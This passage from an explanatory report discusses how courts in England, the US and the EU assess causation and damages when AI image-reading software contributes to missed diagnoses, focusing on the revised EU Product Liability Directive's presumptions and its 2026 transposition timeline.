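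A civil court has to decide for one side. In England and the United States, a claimant normally has to prove that their case is more likely true than not, a standard called the *balance of probabilities*. A relative risk above 2 may meet that standard, but if the evidence leaves the question open, the claimant loses. In the missed-cancer example, the probability that the AI's score caused the miss was between 27% and 60%. It could be above 50%, but on those rates alone the patient has not proved that it is.

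The test is also all or nothing. A patient with a 51% case can recover full damages, while one with a 49% case may get none. Some courts soften this by compensating a patient for the *loss of a chance* of a better outcome.

English courts have resisted compensating patients for lost chances. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him 25% of full damages for the disability, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, overturned that award because he would probably have been disabled anyway. French courts do compensate for lost chances, and in 2008 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed it in medical malpractice cases.

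A court that accepts this approach can convert the range for the probability of causation into a range for damages. Suppose the missed cancer caused harm worth €100,000, and finding it earlier would have had a 50% chance of preventing that harm. If that chance is independent of the probability of causation, the patient's lost chance was between 13.5% and 30%, worth €13,500 to €30,000.

The standard of proof varies within Europe too. Bird & Bird's *Has the revised product liability directive reversed the burden of proof* reports that in 2021 an appeal court in Barcelona required a claimant to prove causation "conclusively", and not by judgements of probability. A court that takes this view might find even a probability of causation of at least 90% insufficient.

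### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The revised directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, by the national standard of proof. But courts must presume some of this in certain circumstances:

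| Circumstance | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

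The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. To obtain disclosure, the claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, and an investigator's finding that the software could have contributed might help.

Disclosure won't necessarily produce a human baseline. A court can require a manufacturer to compile a new document from evidence it already has, such as a table of test results, but the directive doesn't mention requiring a new study. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, which matters if a hospital that the patient isn't suing holds the unaided error rates. A manufacturer that withholds its data faces a presumption that the product was defective, but that presumption doesn't cover whether the defect caused the harm.

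The presumption for excessively difficult cases may therefore matter most for AI. The directive's preamble notes that national courts often demand a high degree of probability, but says that a claimant in such a case needs to show only that the defect is a "likely" cause. It gives no percentage for "likely". The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or how that makes causation hard to prove.

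The directive also changes the comparison. It covers harm caused by a *defect*, so the natural counterfactual is a radiologist using the same product without the defect, rather than a radiologist with no software. Suppose radiologists miss a certain bleed 60% of the time when working alone, 60% after a wrong "normal" result and 10% after a correct alert. The minimum probability of causation is zero compared with no software, but 83% compared with working software. An unresolved error can therefore still lead to liability if the software was defective.

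One missed bleed doesn't prove a defect, because the test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect. But if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm's is, courts must take any failure to prevent it into account. A court might treat some image-reading software as that kind of product. If it finds a defect, the radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although national law may let the manufacturer recover part of it from others.

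These rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The date in the directive was originally 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. An image reader that went on sale in 2025 stays under the old rules, though a substantial update after the cut-off could bring it under the new ones.

Patients will also depend on national laws, which EU countries have to pass by 9 December, and several may be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished by about August: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue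 Produkthaftung* (2026). Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain there.

The directive doesn't cover a claim that a hospital or radiologist used the software carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The proposal would have presumed causality for victims who could show a relevant breach of duty and a reasonably likely link with the AI's performance (EUbusiness), but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, a patient who sues the hospital over how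 its staff used the software has to prove causation under national law, without the directive's presumptions.
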